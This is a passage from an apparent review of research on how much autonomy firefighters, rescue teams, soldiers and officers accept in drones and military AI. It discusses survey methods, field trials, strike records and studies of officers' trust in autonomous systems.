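An effect alone can't show whether people find a level of autonomy acceptable. Removing supervision would have an effect of −2 whether it lowered a rating from 9 to 7, which most people would call acceptable, or from 5 to 3, which they wouldn't. The marginal mean is therefore more useful for judging what a brigade will accept.

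Comparisons between groups need marginal means as well. Suppose firefighters rate supervised drones 8 and unsupervised ones 6, while police officers rate them 5 and 4. Removing supervision lowers the rating by two points among firefighters and one point among police. This could suggest that firefighters are more opposed to unsupervised drones, although they rate them two points higher than police do. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, warn that published studies often make this kind of comparison, and recommend reporting marginal means.

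Many conjoint experiments ask people to choose between two options instead of rating them. A firefighter shown two drones has to pick one even if they would ban both, so the choices show which drone people prefer but not whether they would accept it. Hainmueller and colleagues asked for both a choice and a rating.

Averages can also hide the conditions that matter most to operators. In the invented brigade, removing supervision lowers the rating by one point if the drone only searches and by three if it also drops kits, so the average of −2 doesn't describe either task. The average also depends on how often each task appears in the scenarios, and would have been −1.5 if three quarters of them had been search only. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest weighting the combinations by how common they are in real life. For a drone, those weights would come from the brigade's mission records.

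The method assumes that earlier scenarios don't affect later ratings. A firefighter who has just read about a drone that detects 90% of people may rate the next one more harshly if it detects only 60%. Researchers can check for this by comparing people's first ratings with their later ones. They may also have to exclude impossible combinations, such as a drone that has no radio link but that its operator can call back at any moment.

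### Interviews after a field trial

People who answer a scenario survey may never have seen an autonomous drone. In a field trial, a crew uses one on an exercise, and researchers then ask where it helped, when the crew wanted to take over and what they would have let it do alone. The crew may mention conditions that no survey writer thought of. For example, they might accept an unsupervised search unless a rescue helicopter is in the air.

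Interviews can also explain a rating. Galliott and Wyatt recommend interviews or focus groups with some of their cadets to find out how the cadets' ratings of risks and benefits relate to their willingness to deploy.

A dozen interviews can't show what share of a fire service holds a view, and the crew will have judged one drone on one day. If it flew well, they haven't seen it fail. They may also be polite if the engineers who built the drone are asking the questions. It would make sense to interview a few crews first, then put the conditions they mention into a conjoint experiment to find out how many others agree.

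### Who answers, and who might see the answers

Many of these surveys use convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach and willing to answer. Ozyurek emailed students at one aviation college, received 88 responses and discarded 36 because they were incomplete. Randomizing the scenarios doesn't correct for who responds. Suppose 70% of drone enthusiasts in a fire service accept unsupervised search, compared with 40% of everyone else. If enthusiasts make up 20% of the service but 60% of respondents, the survey will show 58% acceptance when the true figure is 46%.

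People answering hypothetical scenarios also don't face the consequences of their answers. A firefighter at a desk can insist that each drone have its own supervisor, but at a fire with four drones and only two people free to watch them, that rule could leave two drones on the ground. Researchers can include this trade-off in the scenario, for instance by saying that the supervisor would otherwise be searching on foot. They still can't reproduce the smoke or the fatigue, and even in a simple computer task, Army aviators' trust scores did not predict how much they used automation.

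Soldiers may also hesitate to rate a new drone badly if a commander has publicly backed it, especially if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. Lushenko expects such pressure to be strong in the military, where leaders set the norms. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that conjoint experiments may reduce this pressure, because a soldier who rejects an autonomous drone can point to its other features as the reason.

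Pressure from superiors affects the two conjoint statistics differently. If it raises every rating by one point, the marginal means are a point too high, but the effect of autonomy doesn't change because ratings for supervised and unsupervised drones rise equally. If the commander has praised autonomy in particular, soldiers may raise their ratings only for unsupervised drones, and the survey will then underestimate how much they mind losing supervision.

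## How much autonomy do emergency responders accept?

Emergency responders seem fairly willing to let a drone fly and search by itself, but many want a person to check what it finds and decide what to do about it. The evidence comes from interviews, two field trials, a few small surveys and one rescue team's records. None of these studies asked a large sample of responders to rate the same drone at several levels of autonomy, so they give no good estimate of how many would accept a drone that acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in, or one that acts without any supervision.

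### Two fire exercises in Switzerland

The most realistic evidence comes from Li and colleagues, because crews worked alongside the drones before giving their opinions. The two exercises involved 67 firefighters from Swiss volunteer brigades. The drones signalled to them with sounds and lights, including a beam that pointed out victims, and crews could also follow the drones on a screen. The researchers held 50 interviews, half of them with fire service members.

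Many interviewees wanted the drone to propose an action and a human to decide on it, which is step 4 or 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale of automation. Some feared that crews would come to rely on the drones too much. Interviewees held these views even though the drones arrived five to ten minutes sooner than the crews.

Pilots flew the supposedly autonomous drones without the firefighters' knowledge, a common way to test a robot's design before writing its software. The firefighters were judging human flying skill, and they might have been less welcoming to software that got stuck behind a chimney or circled the wrong building. But they wanted a human to make the decisions even when the drone flew as well as a person, which suggests that better flying software alone would not persuade them to hand over those decisions.

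### Flying and searching

How responders use automation can reveal more than what they say about it. In *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety*, Ray, Singer and Ahmed (2022) reviewed 114 incidents in which the Boulder Emergency Squad, a Colorado rescue team, used drones between 2016 and 2021. They drew on detailed logs, interviews with other rescuers and their own experience as responders.

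The team's drones could search an area automatically by flying back and forth in parallel lines, but pilots rarely used this on searches because it took too long to set up and searched all ground the same way. A missing person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than lying in the field next to it, so a pilot wants to slow down over the ditch and look at it from several angles. In the mountains, the automatic pattern also couldn't follow the rise and fall of the ground. The team never used autonomous functions at wildfires because of the terrain, the weather and the nature of the work.

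The same team often used automatic flight to photograph crime scenes, accidents and burned-out buildings. Nothing moves at these scenes, and the aim is to cover every part of them. At several incidents, pilots also pressed the button that makes the drone fly home, even though the drone was working properly and they could have flown it back themselves.

The pilots used automation when the task was predictable and ignored it when it didn't suit the search, so they had no general objection to a drone that flies itself. Their records are weaker evidence about current drones, because most of the faults they found in the search pattern were engineering problems that newer software may have solved.

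Firefighters also see uses for drones that need much less attention from a pilot. *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* reports interviews with 15 firefighters from around the world, in which the leading use identified for a swarm of drones was long patrols to look for wildfires. In Finland, *Autonomous Drone Swarm Concept of Operations to Support Wildfire Management* drew on seven expert interviews and a workshop to plan how a semi-autonomous swarm could help. Both projects started from the idea of a swarm, so they are better evidence of where firefighters would use one than of how many want one.

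### Interpreting images

Responders become more cautious when software interprets a drone's images. Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023) interviewed five volunteers from mountain rescue teams in England, Scotland and Wales for *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*. They asked the volunteers how they would search for someone missing in a national park, with and without a drone, and what they would think of software that labelled objects in the drone's images and gave a confidence estimate for each label.

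The volunteers indicated that they would probably check an automated detection against what they knew about the missing person before accepting it. For example, if the software detected someone far from where an elderly walker was last seen, the team might dismiss the sighting because the walker could not have got that far. They would also consider the object's size, shape and movement, and might send the drone back for a closer look. The search manager would then decide whether to send anyone.

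This makes sense for a small team, since anyone sent to a false sighting has to stop searching somewhere else. But the checks rely on the team's assumptions, which may be wrong. A walker who was fitter than the family thought, or who had accepted a lift, could fail the distance test and still be the person in the picture. Checking detections also doesn't help find people the software has missed, and the volunteers' caution about sightings doesn't show that they would be equally cautious when the software detects no one.

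Firefighters in Thailand, too, often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to relying solely on an autonomous drone, according to *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, a position paper by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues. The paper further discusses their interviews with 15 firefighting professionals there about their experience with drones and the help they would like from them, first reported in *Firefighting with Drone Assistance* (2025).

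One coordinator said alerts from automatically processed sensor data could be ambiguous, so the team asked the pilot to confirm them before acting. In the researchers' field trials, a firefighter worried that an automated audio alert would leave out important context and said, "I'd rather get a direct call from a human operator". Several others found a drone's lights easy to understand but said audio messages added to the information overload. Li and colleagues had found the same problem with spoken instructions in Switzerland.

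The firefighters were mainly talking about who interprets the information and passes it on, which doesn't require a human pilot at the controls. A drone could fly itself while a trained person watched the video and radioed the crew. The position paper doesn't report how many of the 15 preferred a pilot. Thai brigades often get whatever drones are available instead of ones that suit their needs, so some of the distrust may be a reasonable response to unsuitable equipment.

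### How accurate would the software have to be?

Some responders have given a figure for the reliability they want. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders from eight countries, including firefighters, medical staff and commanders. The researchers asked about robots, including drones, that can recognise what their sensors pick up. Such a robot might report that an object is a gas tank, how far away it is and whether it is dangerous.

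On average, the responders rated the usefulness of this information for understanding a situation at 3.6 out of 5. Twenty of them also said how accurate it would have to be, and on average they wanted 74.6% accuracy before they would trust it and 67.8% before they would find it useful. Most people's threshold for usefulness was no higher than their threshold for trust, so some would apparently use information they didn't fully trust.

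The other two responders gave answers that may be more sensible than a percentage. One would accept any level of accuracy as long as crews knew what it was. The other thought the required accuracy depended on the situation but should be better than human perception.

Whether a real detector reaches the responders' threshold of 74.6% depends on what "accuracy" means. On standard test images, the better of Manzini and Murphy's two detectors would pass, whether accuracy means the share of people it found or the share of its detections that were right. But in the search for the missing hiker in Japan, people thought at most about 0.3% of the flagged images were worth passing on to the search teams. A few of the rest may have been correct detections of search team members, but the detector must still have been far below the threshold.

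Missing people are so rare in search images that almost no detector could meet the threshold of 74.6% correct alarms. In the example with 5,000 images, the detector raised about 100 false alarms, but it could raise only one or two to meet that threshold.

A threshold of about 75% is also wrong for most decisions in a search. It is too strict for alarms, which are quick to check, and may be too lenient for ruling out a slope. If the team leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the walker is on a slope, and the drone would detect 75% of people there, a report of "no person found" still leaves a 20% chance that the walker is there, and few leaders who knew that would be comfortable ruling out the slope.

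The average threshold may also be lower than responders in general would want. Ruan and colleagues recruited people through their own professional contacts, and found that most of them liked robots and might judge robots leniently. The average also doesn't show what share of responders would accept a particular detector. If half wanted at least 55% accuracy and half wanted at least 95%, the average would be 75%, but a detector with 80% accuracy would satisfy only half of them.

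### Giving advice and approving flights

Many of the people in the Swiss trials said they wanted advice from a drone, as long as a human made the final decision. There is less evidence on whether responders would let software make decisions that directly affect their work, such as whether a drone may take off.

*Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of Americans about software that would approve or refuse requests to fly in controlled airspace. Of the 96 responses, 46 were usable. Most came from certified drone pilots and hobbyists, and only four people described themselves as emergency responders.

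Each participant read up to five imaginary requests, decided whether to approve them and rated the importance of factors such as the pilot, the drone, the mission and the weather. They could also comment on automating these decisions. Some rejected it outright ("Don't use AI for this"). Others would accept it if a person could monitor the system and intervene, especially in complex missions. One person who had seen the survey on social media asked how AI could judge the urgency of an incident.

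That last objection matters a lot to rescue teams. Software that treated a rescue flight like a roof inspection could keep a drone on the ground while someone was drowning. A human reviewer could recognise the emergency, but the rescue team might have to wait for one. Gohar and colleagues expect there to be too many drone flights for people to approve manually, and suggest that software could make routine decisions while people handle complex cases and appeals.

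Participants disagreed about the right decisions. In one scenario, a novice pilot who had once crashed a different drone into a house wanted to inspect a building in good weather. Eleven people approved the flight, 13 refused it and two were unsure. If people disagree this much, putting one of them in charge won't necessarily make the decisions fairer or more consistent.

The survey's evidence of distrust in automated approval comes from optional comments, so it can't show how common that distrust is among responders, or even among drone pilots. The comments are most useful as a source of objections that a larger survey could test.

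### Speaking to people and flying near them

Rescue drones can also give instructions to the public, for example by telling people trapped by a fire which way to go. Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu surveyed 26 emergency professionals in the UK about this in 2023 (*Taking a leap of faith*, 2025). Seventeen worked in fire and rescue services, and the others included four medical professionals and a cave rescuer. The survey covered autonomous systems in general, not just drones.

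Nineteen of the 26 agreed that such systems could issue instructions in emergencies, six neither agreed nor disagreed, and one disagreed. (The paper reports the last figure as 0.04%, but one person in 26 is about 4%.) The advantages they mentioned most often were reaching people in places that are hard to get to, providing information and keeping responders out of danger.

The responders' most common worry was reliability, which came up eight times. They also worried that the public might not listen to a machine, and six comments called for educating people about these systems first. These comments suggest how responders think the public would react. They don't show what someone in a smoky stairwell would do if a drone told them to turn back, or how far the responders themselves would trust a drone to choose the safest way out.

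The public's reaction may also depend on which service sends the drone. Several respondents thought the public already trusted firefighters, and one said people became suspicious of fire crews when they helped the police. If they are right, people might follow instructions from a fire service's drone but ignore them if they came from a police drone.

Even without a spoken message, a drone can affect the people below it. Ray and colleagues describe a missing person who heard the drone and was roused enough to call for help. In another search, the noise alerted a fugitive, who may have escaped because of it. In a third, suspects hid in a ditch because they thought the drone could easily see them, and a police dog team found them there. The mountain rescue researchers warn that the noise could frighten a vulnerable person into hiding from searchers.

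Whether a drone should approach someone depends on things its camera may not show, such as whether the person is lost, suicidal or on the run. A drone that automatically descends to inspect every warm shape could therefore do harm even if its detector never made a mistake. This is a good reason to accept less autonomy near people than over empty ground.

Few of these findings come from police officers, although police forces use drones in some of the most dangerous incidents. The Boulder team has flown for police at raids, sieges and a supermarket shooting, where at least four drones from several agencies kept all sides of the building in view. In California, the Chula Vista Police Department launches drones from a central location so that officers can assess an incident sooner. Neither example shows how much those officers would let a drone do by itself, and they may not agree with firefighters,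 because a police drone is often following someone who doesn't want to be found.

### Acceptance drops in an emergency

Responders may accept an autonomous machine for routine work but not for emergencies. The clearest evidence comes from *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026), a survey of 34 people at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked respondents to imagine working aboard a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals, first on an ordinary journey and then on an emergency run.

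The respondents trusted the ambulance less on an emergency run, were less willing to ride in it, felt more anxious and expected less benefit to safety. The level of autonomy was the same in both cases, so a survey about "autonomous ambulances" in general would not have shown the difference. In written comments, ten people worried about the difficulties of emergency driving, such as the unpredictable behaviour of other road users and the need for human judgement.

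Their answers about blame suggest another reason for caution. When asked who would be most responsible if the ambulance crashed on an ordinary journey, 21 of the 34 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency run, 19 chose the crew. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned them about 85% of the responsibility on average, even though the crew would not be driving.

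One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was in control, which seems reasonable. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A search leader who would have to explain a missed casualty to the family could likewise insist on making the decisions, however good the drone was.

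The results may not apply directly to drones, because an ambulance crew would be risking their own lives and a drone carries nobody. All respondents also rated the ordinary journey first, which may have encouraged them to give a different answer for the emergency. Still, the survey suggests that responders who are happy with a self-flying drone at a training exercise might not want it at a real fire.

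### Modest autonomy or full autonomy?

Ray and colleagues conclude that responders need drones with modest but dependable autonomy. They argue that developers should spend less effort on sophisticated systems meant to work immediately with little supervision, because such systems tend to be brittle and unreliable. They prefer software that requires little training and handles basic piloting, so that operators can move around and pay attention to the incident.

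Their main reason is that emergencies change faster than anyone can describe them to a computer. In August 2020, the Boulder team sent a drone to watch over a firefighter at a small wildfire started by lightning. When crews reported another strike, the pilot diverted the drone and found a new fire. The team used the drone to find the best route in, then as a beacon to guide arriving firefighters. An autonomous system designed to patrol for smoke would have been useful for only part of that job.

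In *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, a plan for a firefighting ground robot, Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022) state that full autonomy isn't feasible, partly because emergency services don't accept it. They offer no data of their own for the claim about acceptance, and the small studies of responders don't establish it either. Many responders want to keep certain decisions for themselves, but that doesn't mean they reject every machine that can work alone.

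The first argument for greater autonomy is that it could free people for other work. A drone in Boulder may need a pilot, an observer to keep it in sight, a scribe to log flights and battery levels, and someone to study the video, although one person can do several of these jobs. Suppose a mountain rescue team of eight has three drones, and each needs a pilot and someone to watch the video. That would leave two people to search on foot. If one person could supervise all three drones, seven could search.

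Autonomy could also save time. The five to ten minutes that the Swiss drones gained could matter a great deal to someone trapped in a fire. The new wildfire in Colorado measured about 3 metres by 3 when the drone found it. Rain then briefly grounded the drone, and by its next check the fire had grown to about 15 metres by 6, roughly ten times the area. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service, which spent 41 days fighting a moorland fire in 2018, has tested a swarm of self-coordinating drones because it and its partners want drones to detect and suppress fires before they spread out of control.

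Both sides want fewer people per drone, and Ray and colleagues consider the number needed today a major obstacle to using swarms. The two sides disagree mostly about whether software is dependable enough to reduce that number.

The more dependable drones are, the more of them one person can supervise. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone flies for 25 minutes and needs its supervisor's help twice, for three minutes each time. Each drone would take six minutes of the supervisor's attention, so one person could supervise at most four, and only if no two needed help at once. If each drone needed help four times, the limit would be two. A swarm of unreliable drones could need as many people as the same number of drones flown by hand.

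For a search over mixed ground with a trained crew present, the evidence favours modest autonomy. Software can fly the drone and flag possible sightings, while people direct the search and decide what the sightings mean. The case for greater autonomy is strongest on long wildfire patrols over empty land, where often nobody would otherwise be watching. A drone that raised ten false alarms a day could still be useful there, as long as someone checked the pictures before sending a fire engine.

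## How much autonomy do soldiers and officers accept?

Soldiers and officers are mostly comfortable with machines that carry out preset functions under human control. They disagree much more about machines that use force without supervision. Surveys in Australia, the United States and Finland show roughly where their doubts begin, but few respondents were drone operators, and most questions concerned military robots or AI in general.

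The best-known study of military trust in drones is limited in a different way, because it covered only drones that people flew by remote control. It led to a long dispute over whether troops distrust drones and, if so, why.

### Air controllers who wanted a pilot overhead

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) describe their survey of about 450 US troops who helped direct air strikes from the ground. The survey ran from 2014 to early 2015. Some of the troops were joint terminal attack controllers, who can clear an aircraft to attack close to friendly forces. The others were joint fires observers, who pass on target information but can't clear an attack. Macdonald and Schneider gave them combat scenarios and asked whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or an armed drone.

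Most preferred the crewed aircraft, especially when there was a risk of friendly fire. Almost 90% did so when that risk was high and the enemy was nearby, according to figures quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes 63% for scenarios that were very dangerous for both the aircrew and the ground troops. In interviews, controllers also chose one crewed A-10, an attack jet designed to support ground troops, over ten remotely piloted A-10s.

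Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. Their "trust" is closer to an intention to rely on the drone than to the attitude Lee and See describe. They looked for the level of confidence at which controllers become willing to use drones, but couldn't find one. They suggest that confidence in drones may still have been too low to reach that level.

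The survey doesn't show that controllers were unwilling to use drones. A controller who would pick a jet when both are overhead may call in a drone without hesitation when it is the only aircraft there, and by Macdonald and Schneider's definition, that controller trusts the drone.

### Was it just a lack of experience?

Askonas and Howard, who published the first detailed reply, think most of the controllers didn't know armed drones well. Howard had directed both crewed aircraft and drones as a controller with US Marines in Iraq. By their account, armed drones were scarce outside special operations units before about 2010, so few controllers had worked with them often. They expect the distrust to fade as more controllers train with drones and see them perform.

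They also object to the A-10 question because ground troops love that aircraft and find it hard to imagine future aircraft. That objection is weak because both options were A-10s, so affection for the aircraft can't explain a choice between them. But nobody had seen a remotely piloted A-10, so controllers may have assumed it would have the same poor view and radio delays as the drones they knew.

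Macdonald and Schneider answered by checking their data for a link between respondents' experience with drones and their preference for them. On average, respondents said that 20% of the attacks they had controlled involved drones. Those with an above-average share preferred drones slightly more often than the rest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.308).

The test could have missed a fairly large effect. Suppose a third of the 450 respondents had above-average experience, and 20% of the others preferred drones. The survey would then reliably detect a difference only if at least 32% of the experienced group preferred them. Few respondents may have had much experience, even though they had used drones for an average of 20% of their attacks. For example, if four controllers had used drones for 5% of their attacks and a fifth controller for 80%, the average would be 20%.

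Macdonald and Schneider also compared controllers who had more contact with drone crews, in person or by phone, with those who had less. Twice as many of those with more contact preferred drones or had no preference, a difference Macdonald and Schneider call almost significant (p = 0.115). But they also tested three other factors: service in Iraq or Afghanistan, experience controlling armed drones in combat, and the share of attacks involving drones. If none of the four factors mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be nearly 40%. Their data neither confirm nor rule out the idea that familiarity builds trust.

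### What the strike records add

Anderson and colleagues, nine US officers including several senior drone pilots, argued that the survey didn't match what controllers did in combat. Over 70% of Reaper drone strikes in the battle for Sirte in Libya were "danger close", meaning the weapon could injure friendly troops and the ground commander had to explicitly approve the strike. Some targets were within 25 metres of friendly troops. Across the campaign against the Islamic State, Predator and Reaper drones helped find, track or attack the target in about 81% of US Air Force strikes.

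This is good evidence that controllers were willing to use drones in the situations where the survey found the strongest preference for crewed aircraft, but weaker evidence about what they preferred. Anderson and colleagues explain that a Reaper can stay over a city for a long time and fire a fairly small missile, while jets usually carry bombs that are too large to drop so close to friendly troops. A controller could therefore prefer a crewed aircraft and still choose the Reaper because its missile was less likely to kill those troops.

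Askonas and Howard also point out that drones had caused only one documented friendly-fire incident among US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They acknowledge that crewed aircraft were more numerous. Anderson and colleagues put the drones' share of Air Force strikes in the region at 7% in 2015 and 9% in 2016. If that share was typical and drones were as dangerous to friendly troops as crewed aircraft, there would be about two drone incidents for every 24 involving crewed aircraft. One incident is too close to two to show that drones were safer.

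The criticisms of the sample are more serious. Macdonald and Schneider recruited people through earlier respondents, who may have recommended friends with similar views. They included observers who could not clear an attack, and they did not record who belonged to special operations units, where experience with drones was concentrated. Anderson and colleagues add that about half of Marine controllers also serve as aircrew on crewed aircraft, so they may favour those aircraft. These critics are drone pilots, so they have an obvious interest in the result too.

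Macdonald and Schneider described their results as a snapshot of opinion and technology at the time. They said they wanted to explain the controllers' perceptions, not to establish whether those perceptions were accurate, so the survey can't show that the controllers trusted drones less than the drones' reliability warranted.

### A pilot far away is not the same as no pilot

Predators and Reapers have human crews who talk to the controller by radio, as a jet's crew would. The survey therefore compared pilots in the cockpit with pilots on the ground, and respondents did not rate drones that choose their own targets. Macdonald and Schneider still drew lessons from it for increasingly autonomous weapons.

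Whether the results apply to autonomous drones depends on why controllers preferred a crewed aircraft. Some seem to have wanted a pilot who shared their danger, and they would presumably also object to an autonomous drone. Others may have disliked the drone's narrow view of the battlefield. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from a Washington think tank, calls this the "soda straw" problem, in which the pilot sees sharp video of a small area but little of what surrounds it. Software that monitored a wider area could help, so these controllers might welcome more autonomy. The survey doesn't show how many controllers were in each group.

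### Which robots would Australian cadets deploy with?

The 2019 survey by Galliott and Wyatt described four "potentially lethal robots" that differed in autonomy and asked Australian cadets which they would deploy with. The table shortens the descriptions, and a note in Galliott and Wyatt's *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021) gives them in full.

| Robot | Willing or somewhat willing | Unsure | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
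|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls every function | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| A human controls it, but it performs some preset functions alone | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| It makes preset decisions about using force in set areas, without direct human oversight | 52% | 17% | 32% |
| It sets and completes its own tasks anywhere, without human input, and learns from its mistakes | Not reported | Not reported | About 47% |

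Cadets' willingness to deploy with the robot fell most when it could use force without direct oversight, though about half would still have deployed with it. Such a robot is similar to a drone that a soldier launches to attack anything that fits its target description inside a marked area.

Under the Pentagon's definition, this robot would probably be an autonomous weapon, because no operator selects the individual targets. Galliott and Wyatt compare it to a semi-autonomous weapon. That comparison could lead readers to conclude that cadets were split over semi-autonomous weapons, even though nearly nine in ten would have worked with a robot that performed only preset functions under human control.

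In Galliott and Wyatt's figures, 42% of navy cadets, 48% of army cadets and 50% of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the most independent robot. The average, weighted by group size, is about 47%, slightly short of the majority they report. They may have counted unsure cadets as opponents, as they do elsewhere when they describe 189 of 365 army cadets as uncomfortable with the robot that uses force in set areas.

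The most independent robot has far more autonomy than an ordinary autonomous drone. It sets its own tasks, works in any environment and changes its behaviour as it learns. A cadet could reject this robot but accept a drone that searches one valley for one type of tank. Even so, about 13% of the cadets were fully willing to deploy with it, only slightly fewer than the 16% for the robot that used force in set areas.

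The cadets seemed to worry more about losing control of a robot than about accountability. About 76% rated loss of human control as an important risk, compared with 59% for accountability problems. Between 83% and 89% said it was important that robots could reduce harm to civilians, allies or Australian forces, but fewer than 12% said the same about enemy fighters.

Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, conclude from survey data that cadets at the same academy were open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. That seems fair, although nearly all the respondents were aged 18 to 24 and had yet to command troops in combat. They also answered in 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has since given armies many more examples of drones in use.

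### Senior US officers and full autonomy

Lushenko's conjoint experiment is the most detailed study of how autonomy affects officers' trust in military AI. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Most were between 36 and 55. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer judged nine scenarios, giving more than 800 ratings. That article and the 2026 journal paper describe the same survey, so they should be counted as one finding. The date, colleges, nine features and several of the officers' comments all match.

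Each officer imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopted a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. The scenarios varied these nine features at random:

- whether the technology was based on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, protection or collecting intelligence
- how precise it was
- whether a person operated it manually, shared control with it (mixed-initiative), or left it fully autonomous
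- how many civilians died
- how many US soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- whether nobody, the United States or an international body regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy, or about 3.7 and 3.4 on the original scale. Full autonomy lowered trust by roughly a third of a point, but the average stayed above the neutral score of 3 (the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 3.2).

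Manual control also scored below shared control, though above full autonomy, so the officers did not simply want as much human control as possible. Some may have thought a person working alone would be too slow or make more mistakes. Lushenko interprets the result as a struggle to find the right amount of oversight.

An average just above neutral can result from very different sets of opinions. If half the officers trusted a fully autonomous system, a quarter were neutral and a quarter distrusted it, the average could be 3.4. It would also be about 3.4 if 36% chose "trust", 64% were neutral and nobody distrusted it. An army would face much more resistance in the first case. At least one officer in the survey was firmly opposed, writing, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight".

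### Autonomy compared with civilian deaths

The conjoint design also shows how strongly autonomy affected trust compared with other features. The table gives the average change in trust when one feature changed.

| Change in the scenario | On the 0 to 1 scale | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
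| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths had more than three times the effect of full autonomy. The average rating was also below neutral at the highest number of deaths, at 0.47 (2.9 out of 5). But the officers were comparing a technology that killed at most two civilians with one that killed far more, and one officer mentioned a scenario with 1,000 to 2,000 deaths. Moving from shared control to full autonomy is a much smaller change. So the result doesn't show that officers would accept an autonomous drone in exchange for saving a few civilians.

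If the effects of autonomy and precision simply add up, a fully autonomous system with maximum precision would score about the same as a shared-control system with moderate precision (0.11 − 0.09 = +0.02). Officers seem to treat human control partly as a protection against mistakes, and to need it less when they expect fewer errors.

Their trust fell by 0.12, or about half a point out of five, when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from a strike system "without a human to hold accountable". As in the earlier truck example, software that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about half the trucks it identifies as military if few of the trucks are.

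Average trust was nearly the same under US regulation (0.66) and international regulation (0.67), although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. Officers apparently cared that the technology was regulated, but hardly cared who regulated it. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space didn't matter to them either. This makes it somewhat more reasonable to apply the results to drones, even though the survey wasn't specifically about them.

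Lushenko presents the paper as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the scenarios fit that description poorly. They concern a new technology that army forces use for strikes, protection or intelligence, not AI that advises a president or general. In his 2024 article, Lushenko says the same experiment is about working with AI on the battlefield, which seems closer to what the officers read. He argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios.

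Younger people may accept less reliable machines. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American students training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission. If a lieutenant and a colonel agree to use a drone "when it is accurate enough", the lieutenant could accept a higher error rate than the colonel expects.

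### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

Officers can want their army to adopt a system that they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment on this, run at the same two colleges in the same month. Each officer read one scenario and rated both trust and support from 1 to 5. In the scenarios, the AI made either battlefield or strategic decisions, and either a human or a machine oversaw it. A comparison group read about military AI without those details.

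Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower than the comparison group's, and their support was 18.3% lower. When a human oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 10.5% lower.

The gap between trust and support appeared mainly when machines both made and oversaw battlefield decisions. Officers supported this arrangement significantly more than they trusted it, and they supported it more than the other three arrangements. It is the closest of the four to an armed drone that acts without human involvement.

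Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to endorse a kind of warfare their leaders promote. He put this more strongly in a podcast with two philosophers (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*), where he said military culture had taught senior officers to support capabilities they don't trust. The experiment can't establish this explanation, because it did not vary what commanders had said or test whether officers were hiding their real views.

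Supporting a weapon without trusting it can also be reasonable if the alternative is worse, such as sending a patrol in which someone will probably die. Officers in the experiment who worried that the United States would fall behind its rivals trusted military AI more, so concern about competition seems to affect trust as well as support.

Although the officers' support was higher than their trust, they were not necessarily enthusiastic. If their average trust was 2.4 and their average support was 2.8, both would be below neutral. Lushenko describes the officers as generally distrustful, and writes that both their trust and their support were lower than the excitement about military AI would suggest. Someone planning to introduce an autonomous drone would therefore need to ask about both, because support for buying it might be a poor predictor of whether soldiers will use it.

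### Officers in Finland and Britain

Finnish officers were willing to give AI a large role as long as people remained involved. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Most had served for ten to fifteen years. The response rate was 69%, much higher than in many such surveys.

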